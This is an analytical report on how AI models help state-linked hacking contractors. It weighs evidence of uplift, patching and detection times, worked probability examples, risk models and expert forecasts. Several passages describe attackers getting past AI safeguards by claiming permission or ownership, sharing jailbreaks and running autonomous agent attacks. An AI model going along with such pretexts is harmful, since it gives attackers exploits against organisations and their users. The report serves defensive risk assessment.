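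The four hours of preparation are stronger evidence of uplift than the number of victims, which isn't proof by itself. Attackers broke into tens of thousands of Exchange servers in 2021 without AI agents, and simple scripts can spread an exploit quickly once somebody has written it. A contractor that can prepare an attack in four hours can act on many more newly published flaws, including those in SharePoint, before its targets install the fixes.

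Hultquist said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly pursue known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports Google's forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks will emerge within three to six months, between February and May 2027. The forecast will be hard to score because the article gives no probability and people could disagree about what counts as sophisticated.

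Google found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own attack framework, likely for espionage, and saw someone use the open-source framework CAIRN against American aerospace targets. The only clear contractor in reports on Google's November findings was instead building a platform to run more than 100,000 fake social media accounts, and planned to sell the platform to its own government and to foreign clients.

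### How much the operator's skill matters

Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Cisco's Talos found instead that an operator's existing skill largely determined how much AI could help. Talos used a different kind of evidence, the logs and instruction files that AI programming tools had left on attackers' machines. These records covered several developers' models and showed what the attackers asked for, how the work went and where it failed.

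At the low end of the skill range, one operator wanted software to flood websites with traffic. The operator knew little about programming but already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. An AI model built the basic tool but resisted later requests as the purpose became clear. The operator could not fix or improve the tool without the model, and had to argue with it again whenever something broke.

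Another operator knew a lot about sending bulk email but little about software. The model built a large system that recorded deliveries and bounces, but it also caused many of the faults it later had to repair. Throughout the period Talos could see, the system failed to sign its messages properly, and Gmail began limiting them. The operator understood email well enough to notice when the statistics were impossible, but someone without that knowledge might have trusted them.

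A French-speaking operator used a model to turn public research on React2Shell, a web software flaw, into a system for collecting passwords and access keys. A fast scanner looked for vulnerable servers, and a slower program broke in and copied the secrets it found. One folder alone held 3,048 files. Talos rated the operator as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable intruder, and noted that the tools contained wrong labels, duplicated code and features that did not work.

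The most skilled people in the collection built effective attack platforms or produced a steady supply of zero-days to report or sell. Talos calls AI a force multiplier for them.

AI can improve amateurs' results and still help experts more, so these findings fit Anthropic's cases better than its slogan suggests. The hacktivist and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates achieved more than people in their position could have a few years earlier. But GTG-20006, which showed the clearest signs of professional experience, reached the most sensitive targets, and Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

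A contractor's results with AI therefore depend on its staff. Even if AI helped i-Soon's technicians more relative to where they started, a team like Sichuan Silence's could discard the model's false leads faster and would be more dangerous.

Talos' evidence over-represents careless attackers, because a disciplined team would delete its logs or keep them on a private machine. Even so, most of the attackers Talos studied got past safeguards, often by claiming permission or ownership.

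### What the companies can see, and why they publish

Each company sees only part of an attack. A developer that bans an account sees even less, because the group using it may switch to another provider's model.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how often contractors misuse Claude, how many attempts fail or what share of attackers are spies. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's Hultquist has suggested all attackers now use AI in some capacity. If that is even roughly true, knowing that an intrusion involved AI is no longer very informative. A useful report has to show what AI helped the attackers do faster or better.

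Commercial interests affect how companies present misuse. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) uses the November findings to promote the company's own AI security product. Anthropic closed its account of GTG-1002 by recommending that defenders use AI. A developer that reports misuse advertises its model's power and the quality of its monitoring, but it also admits that attackers got useful help. Because these motives conflict, they are a reason to check the claims rather than dismiss them.

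Outside confirmation is the best check on a company's claims, but some of it is less independent than it looks. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise* reports that Microsoft blamed Storm-0940 for the ConnectWise attack, and that ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, said his company's evidence supported the same conclusion. But The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes a ConnectWise advisory that says its evidence included intelligence from Microsoft, so the two companies may be relying partly on the same information.

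Important numbers are often missing too. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft as saying that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Microsoft has not said how many, so readers can't tell whether this was a limited campaign affecting ten organizations or one affecting several hundred, which would make it one of the most serious intrusions through cloud accounts so far.

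Information is even scarcer for the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in the period to August 2026, which is some evidence that restricted access and strong safeguards work. The Zhipu employees' decision to give up on Fable's answers is further evidence of this. But the public had access to Fable for only about two months of that period, and relatively few organisations had access to Mythos, so attackers had limited opportunity to misuse either model.

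The absence of cases is stronger evidence that no misuse occurred if Anthropic's detection is good, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate. As a hypothetical example, if three groups had misused these models and Anthropic had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all three about 12% of the time. At a 20% chance, it would miss all three about half the time.

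## Measurements of how quickly flaws are fixed and attacks detected

The attacker who went from an empty workspace to a working PaperCut attack in four hours found vulnerable servers at 395 organisations. An exploit's usefulness depends on what the attacker can reach before owners install a fix, and what they can take before somebody notices. Most measurements of patching and detection times cover 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview existed, so they provide a baseline for judging AI's effect but little evidence of the effect itself.

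### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, so attacks began, on average, a week before the fix came out. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days from publication to exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Mandiant measures from the release of the fix. Garrity's employer, the security data company VulnCheck, measures from the day a flaw's entry appears in the public CVE catalogue to the earliest evidence of exploitation. It includes every flaw newly found to have been exploited, 495 in that half-year, even those that had been public for years. Means and medians can also differ widely, because one very early attack can pull down the mean. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after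 the fix and a tenth 160 days before it (invented figures), the mean would be −7 days and the median 10 days.

The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication is easier to interpret. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 23.6% for 2024 and about 29% for 2025, and Garrity's figure for early 2026 is 23.4%. About three-quarters of exploited flaws were therefore public before anyone saw an attack, so faster exploit-building could matter for most of them.

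It is less clear whether attackers are already getting faster. The median fell by a third, but Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The companies use different sources and thresholds. Garrity's steady count is a reason to doubt that, by June 2026, AI had sped up attacks in the first month after a flaw's publication, though it doesn't rule out a change since then.

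### How long owners take to install fixes

The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and organisations should fix these first. SecurityWeek (2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations patched 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

Verizon also used more than a billion records from the security company Qualys, in which each flaw on each machine counts as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix. These figures look better than Verizon's 26%, probably because an organisation that patches 99 of its 100 servers has closed 99% of its cases without fully fixing the flaw.

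According to Abbasi, the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, but the number of cases grew almost eightfold in four years, to 527 million. Qualys sells tools for automating this work, so it benefits from the conclusion that people can't keep up. Still, CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers also blame the rise in exploitation more on patching backlogs than on AI.

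CISA (2026) responded on 10 June with a directive telling US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws faster and put off less dangerous ones. The strictest deadline, three days, applies when attackers are already using a flaw, can automate the attack and can gain total control of a system exposed to the internet. Agencies must also check whether an intruder has already used the flaw. They have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, which do not bind private companies or foreign ministries.

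### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 organisations each run one server with the same flaw, and the maker publishes a fix on day 0. A contractor uses the fix to build an exploit, which takes 30 days without AI and one day with it. If owners patch a share *p* of the unpatched servers each week, the number still exposed on day *t* is 10,000 × (1 − *p*)^(*t*/7).

| Share of remaining servers patched each week | Exposed on day 1 | Exposed on day 30 |
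|---|---|---|
| 23% | 9,634 | 3,262 |
| 50% | 9,057 | 513 |
| 90% | 7,197 | Fewer than 1 |

The number of servers, the two building times and the 50% rate are invented. The 23% rate is the steady weekly pace that would leave 35% of servers unpatched after 28 days, as in the Qualys data. The match is rough because Qualys measured from CISA's listing, which may come later than the fix. The 90% rate comes from an Anthropic figure, reported by SecurityWeek, that Windows fixes typically reach 90% of an organisation's managed computers in seven days. Those computers may not restart to complete the installation until day 11, so the real exposure would be higher.

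At the slowest patching rate, the one-day exploit reaches about three times as many servers as the 30-day exploit. At the fastest rate, the 30-day exploit reaches almost no servers, while the one-day exploit still reaches over 7,000. Building exploits faster therefore makes the biggest difference against organisations that patch quickly. To cancel the contractor's gain in the first row, owners would have to patch 67% of servers on the first day.

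A contractor usually wants particular victims. If it had five target ministries, each equally likely to patch at the 23% rate, it could expect to find about 4.8 of them exposed on day 1 and 1.6 on day 30. Even with the slow exploit, it would have an 86% chance of finding at least one exposed if the ministries patched independently.

The example leaves out servers that nobody ever patches. If 9% of owners never installed the fix, 900 servers would stay exposed however long the exploit took to build. The example also leaves out zero-days, which expose all 10,000 servers until the maker learns of the flaw and releases a fix.

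One day is a plausible assumption for a simple target. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took about 12 hours to build its eight exploits for Firefox's code engine. The other models in the test built four in total. Epoch's later attacks on the whole browser took at least half a day each. Nobody has published comparable times for Exchange or SharePoint.

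### What AI has done for defenders

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, more than in all of 2025, when it averaged 21.5 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The total includes the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150. Mozilla attributes roughly another 74 to the same automated system, which also used other models, so AI found about four-fifths of the total.

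The work still needed people, and more than 100 contributed code. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. But Mozilla does not normally build exploits to check how dangerous a flaw is. The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how safe the browser became. Epoch's open-weight model broke into every version it tried that autumn, after the April fixes.

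Anthropic's Project Glasswing covers much more software. By 22 May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. The update did not give the number of flaws the partners had fixed.

Better records exist for the open-source software that Anthropic itself scans. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the early counts, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

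| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received more than six new reports for every fix they released. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The Atlantic Council reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, saw security reports double in a year. Some programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, including curl's, have closed because of backlogs, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

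Maintainers account for only part of the delay, because most of the possible flaws have never been reported to them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and judged 94% of them real, but Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the same review, so some of the 4,458 reports with no known fix are probably false alarms. Some maintainers also release fixes without announcing them, which would make the count of 629 fixes too low.

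Garrity (2026) makes the most detailed criticism, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In September, Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 fixes, but its public ledger listed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. These are good reasons to discount the headline totals, especially those for severe flaws, but they cast little doubt on the flaws that maintainers have confirmed and fixed.

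Some of those flaws are close to the scenario. Anthropic's list includes one in Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging system, that let an outsider bypass the sign-in check and become an administrator, as well as flaws in the mail server Exim and the document software LibreOffice. These examples show AI finding serious mistakes in sign-in and collaboration software that organisations use, though none of the products is made by Microsoft.

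Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the maintainers had fixed by November. The companies had employees to do the work and did not need to coordinate with strangers.

AI can also write fixes, though not yet reliably. noze's *Model-generated patches* describes a study in which 26% of AI-written patches removed the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and another 20% removed it but changed the behaviour. The study used two models and six flaws, so its percentages may not apply to other software.

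### Which side gains more

In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). A company can search its software for flaws before release, using private source code and documentation that an attacker lacks. If it gets a strong model months before contractors do, it can remove flaws before the contractors start looking for them. One design change can also block many attacks. After researchers used certain internal objects to escape the browser's sandbox, Mozilla locked those objects against tampering. Mozilla found in its logs that AI models had repeatedly tried the same approach and failed.

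How much this helps depends on whether defenders and attackers find the same flaws. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, defenders fix 60, and a contractor finds five (again invented figures). If both sides find flaws at random, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the contractor's five remains unfixed. If both use similar models that find the easiest flaws first, all five may already be fixed. There is some evidence of overlap, since Garrity counted 18 Glasswing findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is too few to show how often a contractor's zero-days would also be patched.

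The argument that attackers have the advantage starts with self-hosted servers, whose owners have to install every fix themselves. More fixes mean more work for these owners and more clues for attackers. Microsoft's November update alone covered 1,094 flaws. Cloud providers largely avoid this problem. Microsoft, for example, closed the Entra ID flaw for all its customers in three days.

Garrity thinks that defenders are more likely to benefit and that the danger has been exaggerated. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI, attackers had exploited only 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Only one of the 14 was a Glasswing flaw, in the publishing system Ghost. This is evidence that finding and reporting flaws with AI has not helped attackers on a large scale. But the count covers only reported flaws, so it would miss any that contractors found with AI and kept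 secret. It also ends in June, before anyone with enough computers could run GLM-5.3, a model that can build exploits.

Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but thinks the period before owners install the fixes is dangerous. This is more convincing than concluding that AI favors attackers or defenders overall. Users of cloud services and software that updates itself should benefit soonest. A manufacturer that runs its own SharePoint server and patches it every few months could be worse off for years, even if Microsoft's code improves steadily.

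### Containing an intruder who arrives by a zero-day

No patch stops a zero-day, so the victim has to limit what the intruder can reach and notice the intrusion early. If the SharePoint server's own account has few privileges elsewhere, and administrators never sign in from that machine, the intruder finds fewer credentials for reaching the identity system. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends giving administrators their privileges only when they need them, and keeping the systems that manage virtual machines separate from Active Directory. Without that separation, an intruder can copy a sign-in server's virtual disk and extract its account database without logging in to that server.

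These measures can't protect data on the first machine an intruder compromises. For example, an intruder who controls an Exchange server can read its stored mail without access to anything else. The measures also help less when the flaw is in the identity system, because that system grants the privileges.

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, but the median for espionage was 122 days. These figures cover only intrusions that someone discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate, so they leave out spies who were never caught. The victim's own staff found the first signs in 52% of all cases, and an outside organisation warned the victim in 34%. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand money. A contractor working for a spy agency would have no reason to announce an attack.

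Intruders stay longest on equipment that defenders cannot easily monitor. BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers install on network appliances, stayed in place for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so in an espionage case of median length (122 days) they would already have lost the records of the first 32 days, including any trace of how the intruder got in.

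Good monitoring can still catch attackers who use a zero-day. In 2023, an alarm that the State Department had built itself exposed the hackers who held Microsoft's stolen key. Detection also has to be fast, because an attack at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy would be over in about 15 hours. Detecting a contractor within two weeks would keep it from collecting months of new mail, but by then it could have copied every message already in the mailboxes.

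## Estimates of likelihood and harm

Besides patching rates and detection times, a risk estimate has to include how many teams try to develop exploits, how often AI helps them and how much damage each success does. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for state-linked contractors, so researchers have built models from expert judgement, and government agencies and investors have made forecasts. Small differences in the inputs can change these estimates a lot.

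### A worked example

All the inputs here are invented. Suppose 30 contractor teams each have a 1.5% chance per year, without AI, of using a new exploit to take over a major organisation's sign-in or email system. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.985³⁰, or about 36%.

AI then gives each team a second, independent route, through a model that runs on its developer's servers. A team has an 80% chance of getting access, a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards, a 10% chance of building a working exploit and a 50% chance of using it in time. This route's chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.2%. The chance that at least one team succeeds by either route rises to 1 − (0.985 × 0.988)³⁰, or about 56%.

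With an open-weight model, the team needs no account and can remove the safeguards, so the first two factors become 1. The AI route then has a 5% chance of success, and the total reaches about 86%.

| Version of the example | AI route, per team | At least one team succeeds | Average number of successful teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 36% | 0.45 |
| Hosted model | 1.2% | 56% | 0.80 |
| Hosted model, access certain | 1.5% | 60% | 0.89 |
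| Hosted model, exploit always used in time | 2.4% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Hosted model, safeguards always fail | 4% | 81% | 1.6 |
| Hosted model, exploit always built | 12% | 99% | 4.0 |
| Open-weight model, equally capable | 5% | 86% | 1.9 |
| Open-weight model, half as likely to build the exploit | 2.5% | 70% | 1.2 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the AI route's chance of success, so the factors with the most room to rise matter most. Access is already at 80%, so raising it further would add little. The chance of building an exploit could rise tenfold, and newer models have improved this factor most visibly in tests.

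The hosted model's first two factors multiply to 0.24, so an open-weight model is the better choice unless it is less than about a quarter as likely as the hosted model to build the exploit. GLM-5.3 was well above that level on ExploitBench, where it nearly matched Mythos Preview, but it never broke into Hacktron's remote server.

A team's chance of success without AI matters just as much for judging uplift. If that chance were 5% for each team, at least one team would succeed 79% of the time, and the hosted model would raise this only to 85%. Two people who agree about what AI can do could still disagree about how much it adds if one of them thinks contractors were already succeeding without it.

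#### Why independence fails

Because real teams share jailbreaks, agent frameworks and the same few open-weight models, a single fix can stop them all. If a jailbreak has a 30% chance of working for all 30 teams and otherwise works for none, the chance that at least one team succeeds falls from 56% to 50%. If the teams also share one exploit, so that both steps work for everyone (a 3% chance) or for no one, the chance of at least one success falls to 38%.

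The average number of successful teams is 0.8 in all three versions, but in the last one there is a 3% chance that about 12 teams succeed in a year. Shared tools and defences thus make it more likely that no team succeeds in a given year, and also more likely that many do. Many successful attacks in the same year do more harm if defenders have only a few experts who can respond.

AI-assisted and manual exploit development also overlap. A team that could have broken into a ministry by hand may use AI for the same job, and the same fix may block both methods. Treating AI as a separate route therefore tends to overstate how much risk it adds.

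### What the formal models find

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a much more detailed version of this calculation. Murray and several colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. To estimate the yearly damage from one type of attack, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They calculated the chance of success by splitting an attack into as many as 14 stages, such as gaining access and moving between machines, and multiplying the chances of passing each stage.

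The researchers first estimated these quantities without AI, using past incidents. They then asked how each would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve particular tasks from the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security experts, for the other eight, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

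AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, including espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled spies and slow them down, which was reasonable for 2025 models that made up passwords and discoveries.

But part of the decrease seems to come from how the model calculated averages from estimates. For quantities such as damage, it calculated the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose, hypothetically, that an estimate without AI runs from $2 million to $198 million, with $10 million most likely. The mean is $40 million. If a simulated expert then estimates $8 million to $16 million with AI, with $12 million most likely, the mean drops to $12 million even though the most likely damage has risen. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts did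 give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates.

For the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large, which is another reason not to be reassured by the espionage result. The model's assumption that attackers' current AI can solve 55% of Cybench is also out of date, because Mythos Preview has since solved all of it. The researchers estimated significantly more damage from an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

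None of the nine scenarios closely matches a contractor stealing email through an identity system. The espionage scenario involves a state's top-priority operations, which are far beyond a company like i-Soon. Measuring harm in dollars also suits ransomware better than stolen diplomatic messages. The model leaves out safeguards and any response by defenders. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

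The comparison of the four quantities is more useful. No single quantity explained the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who tried more often would run a greater risk of arrest and need more infrastructure. This reasoning may understate the increase for contractors, because a government customer can protect them from arrest at home.

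#### Where an attack costs the most

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for the stages of a cyberattack that AI could make much cheaper. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they asked ten Google security experts what it would take, without AI, to repeat 13 major attacks, including NotPetya and Storm-0558's intrusion at Microsoft. The experts assumed that a typical Google specialist would do the work, and the researchers priced that specialist's labour at $500,000 a year.

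Weaponisation, the stage in which attackers prepare their exploit or malware, averaged about 36% of an attack's cost, or $206,700. Studying the target averaged another 19%. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, a contractor could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks with the same budget, or 2.2 times as many if studying the target were also free. A tenfold increase would require AI to cut the whole attack's cost by 90%, which supports Anthropic's view that exploits are only part of the problem.

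Cost is an incomplete measure of how much a model would help attackers, though. A company with nobody able to build an exploit may be unable to carry out some attacks at any price it can pay, so a model that builds exploits could make new attacks possible as well as save money. One exploit can also be used against many victims, which lowers the cost per victim. The averages are also sensitive to outliers. The final stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, averaged $525,000, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack.

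These cost estimates are less dated than the capability test that accompanied them. In that test, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. Later models can build exploits that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not.

A more recent model, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), covers intrusions by elite attackers and adjusts for how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards. It assumes that AI gives defenders no benefit, so its total is meant as an upper bound. However, the true total could be higher, because the model treats the extra attacks that AI makes possible as a fraction of today's volume, which could be far too low if agents attack at machine speed.

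The model uses a placeholder for elite attackers' chance of success because expert estimates of how often AI could take over a domain were not yet available. AISI's Zero Energy results now provide some relevant evidence, but they come from one simulated network with no human defenders.

### Official assessments and forecasts

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, judges that companies selling intrusion tools and services will almost certainly add AI to their products. It considers it highly likely that the most significant development will be AI help with finding flaws and building exploits. The NCSC defines "almost certain" as a probability of at least 95% and "highly likely" as 80–90%.

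Both judgements fit the later cases well. The analysts also considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy makes that judgement less secure. But a single such attack by a model on a real organisation would not prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

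The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. This conclusion dated quickly, as Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack within months.

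The review's warning about evidence still applies. Reports of real attacks rarely let analysts confidently attribute a trend to AI, since something else may have caused it. Benchmarks can also overstate or understate the danger. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still described risk assessment as depending mainly on model tests, incident monitoring and expert judgement.

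#### A survey of 272 experts

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to survey experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons. That is about 4.6% a year if the yearly risk is constant over five years.

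GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The 21% estimate also covers biological and autonomous weapons, so it does not measure the risk from hacking alone. The researchers warn against adding the figures for different risks because the categories overlap. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the survey took place in late 2025, before Mythos Preview, and the experts still put the risk from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% when they assumed cost-effective countermeasures.

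The experts may also have had different events in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes one of them, who thought that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Even at $20 billion a year, losses would reach $100 billion in five years. An expert who adds up losses from ordinary crime should therefore answer close to 100%. One who imagines a single disaster might reasonably answer 5%, and the average of the two answers would describe neither belief.

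#### An investor's forecast

The investment firm Bridgewater Associates assumes a one-in-three chance of an economy-destabilising cyberattack within a year when making investment decisions, according to Inc. Russia, which relays Axios interviews with more than 50 people in government, business and security. Dir.bg's *Светът е изправен пред киберкриза*, a Bulgarian account of the same interviews, gives the chance as about 33%.

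Bridgewater's forecast is roughly seven times the survey's yearly rate. Bridgewater made it after a year of rapid progress in AI hacking, but "destabilising" may also be an easier standard to meet than $100 billion in losses. The term isn't clearly defined, so people could disagree about whether the forecast came true. The forecast also covers any cyberattack, including those involving neither contractors nor AI, so it can't serve as an estimate of this scenario.

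### From one organisation's mailboxes to many tenants

In the least harmful cases, a contractor reads one organisation's email and leaves its systems running. i-Soon charged up to $75,000 per inbox, which shows what a customer would pay for the information, but the victim's loss could be much larger or almost nothing.

Cleanup costs are easier to scale with the number of victims. If they averaged $500,000 per organisation (an invented figure), an intrusion into 22 organisations, the number Storm-0558 entered, would cost $11 million. An intrusion into 300 would cost $150 million, and one into 10,000 would cost $5 billion. Reaching the survey's $100 billion would take 200,000 organisations at that average, or 10,000 that each lost $10 million.

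Losses of $10 million each are much more plausible if attackers destroy files or stop business than if they quietly copy email. An espionage contractor could therefore cause a very serious intelligence loss without coming near the survey's financial threshold. If criminals used the same exploit for ransomware, the cost could be far higher. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage without a flaw like Mollema's, which could have given access to nearly every tenant.

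Insurers model even larger events. In 2023, Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Most of the loss would fall on people and businesses whose own systems were never breached but who depend on the one that failed. Disabling a sign-in service used by thousands of organisations could spread losses in a similar way. The Lloyd's figure describes a hypothetical disaster and is not a forecast for the scenario considered here.

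*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by the International Monetary Fund that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Most of that growth came before AI could do much hacking, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers, but it does show why averages can mislead. When a few events cause most of the damage, a short record may not include them. If 99 intrusions cost $1 million each and one cost $10 billion, the average would be about $101 million, and someone who studied a random half of them would have an even chance of missing the $10 billion one.

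According to Inc. Russia, people interviewed by Axios said that an attack able to black out a whole region would probably require a state, and that the effects could stay local because the United States has thousands of separate power companies. Attacks on sign-in and email software are less likely to stay local, because so many organisations use the same few products.

Defensive work can cause outages too. Inc. Russia reports that most of the recent failures at Microsoft, a large US bank and the US aviation authority seemed to result from attempts to protect systems against future attacks. If fear of AI-built exploits leads organisations to install fixes with less testing, some harm will occur even without a successful attack.

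### The case for alarm and the case for doubt

Gordon Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that models like Mythos Preview have shifted the balance towards attackers. He thinks rivals will copy Mythos Preview's abilities within months and that the world cannot repair its software in time. He quotes the investor Lucas Nelson, who says the discovery of flaws is accelerating while "remediation still moves at human speed". The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks adds that power and water systems are especially exposed, because their operators often cannot update old software without risking failures.

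Later events support much of this. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit test about four months after Goldstein's warning, and open-source maintainers have fallen far behind on AI-generated reports. But Goldstein also repeats an unnamed company founder's claim that the model can remain in a system undetected indefinitely. No published test supports this, and evasion is one of the weaker abilities of even newer models. Nelson invests in security companies, and Goldstein advises his firm, so both have an interest in how seriously people take the threat. Hendrycks is mainly concerned about attackers who want to shut down infrastructure, whereas most contractors want to sell information.

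Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives reasons for doubt in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that economies and militaries take decades to absorb technologies as general as electricity, because organisations have to change how they work. Even a team of three OpenAI engineers who built software entirely with AI spent their Fridays for a time cleaning up poor output. Ding is also unconvinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that Mozilla, working with Mythos, found that many of Firefox's defences were fairly strong.

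A reader replied that Ding did not take rapid improvement in AI seriously enough. His argument also applies less well to contractors, which are small and can change their methods without reforming an army. The Changsha operators already had agents searching for zero-days around the clock. Ding's point about defence is stronger, at least for companies that can search and repair their own code as Mozilla did.

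The contractors' record also casts doubt on how much harm AI would add. Many already have working exploits, including some for old flaws that their victims never patched. The counterargument is that the supply of exploits is uneven and each one loses value as system owners install the fix.

Stolen credentials, which Storm-0940 used in the ConnectWise attack, are often cheaper than exploits. This is a good reason to attribute less of the total risk to AI-built exploits, but AI still adds to the risk by helping attackers phish for credentials and sort what they steal.

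States may also hoard their rarest exploits, since each use risks exposing them. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million to replace and each use has a 20% chance of exposing it (invented figures). Each use costs $200,000 on average, far more than i-Soon charged for an inbox, so an agency would save the exploit for its most valuable targets. If AI cut the replacement cost to $40,000, the average cost per use would fall to $8,000, less than i-Soon's lowest price. Agencies could then afford to let contractors use such exploits on ordinary jobs. They would also have less reason to save them, because defenders with similar models might find and fix the same flaws first.
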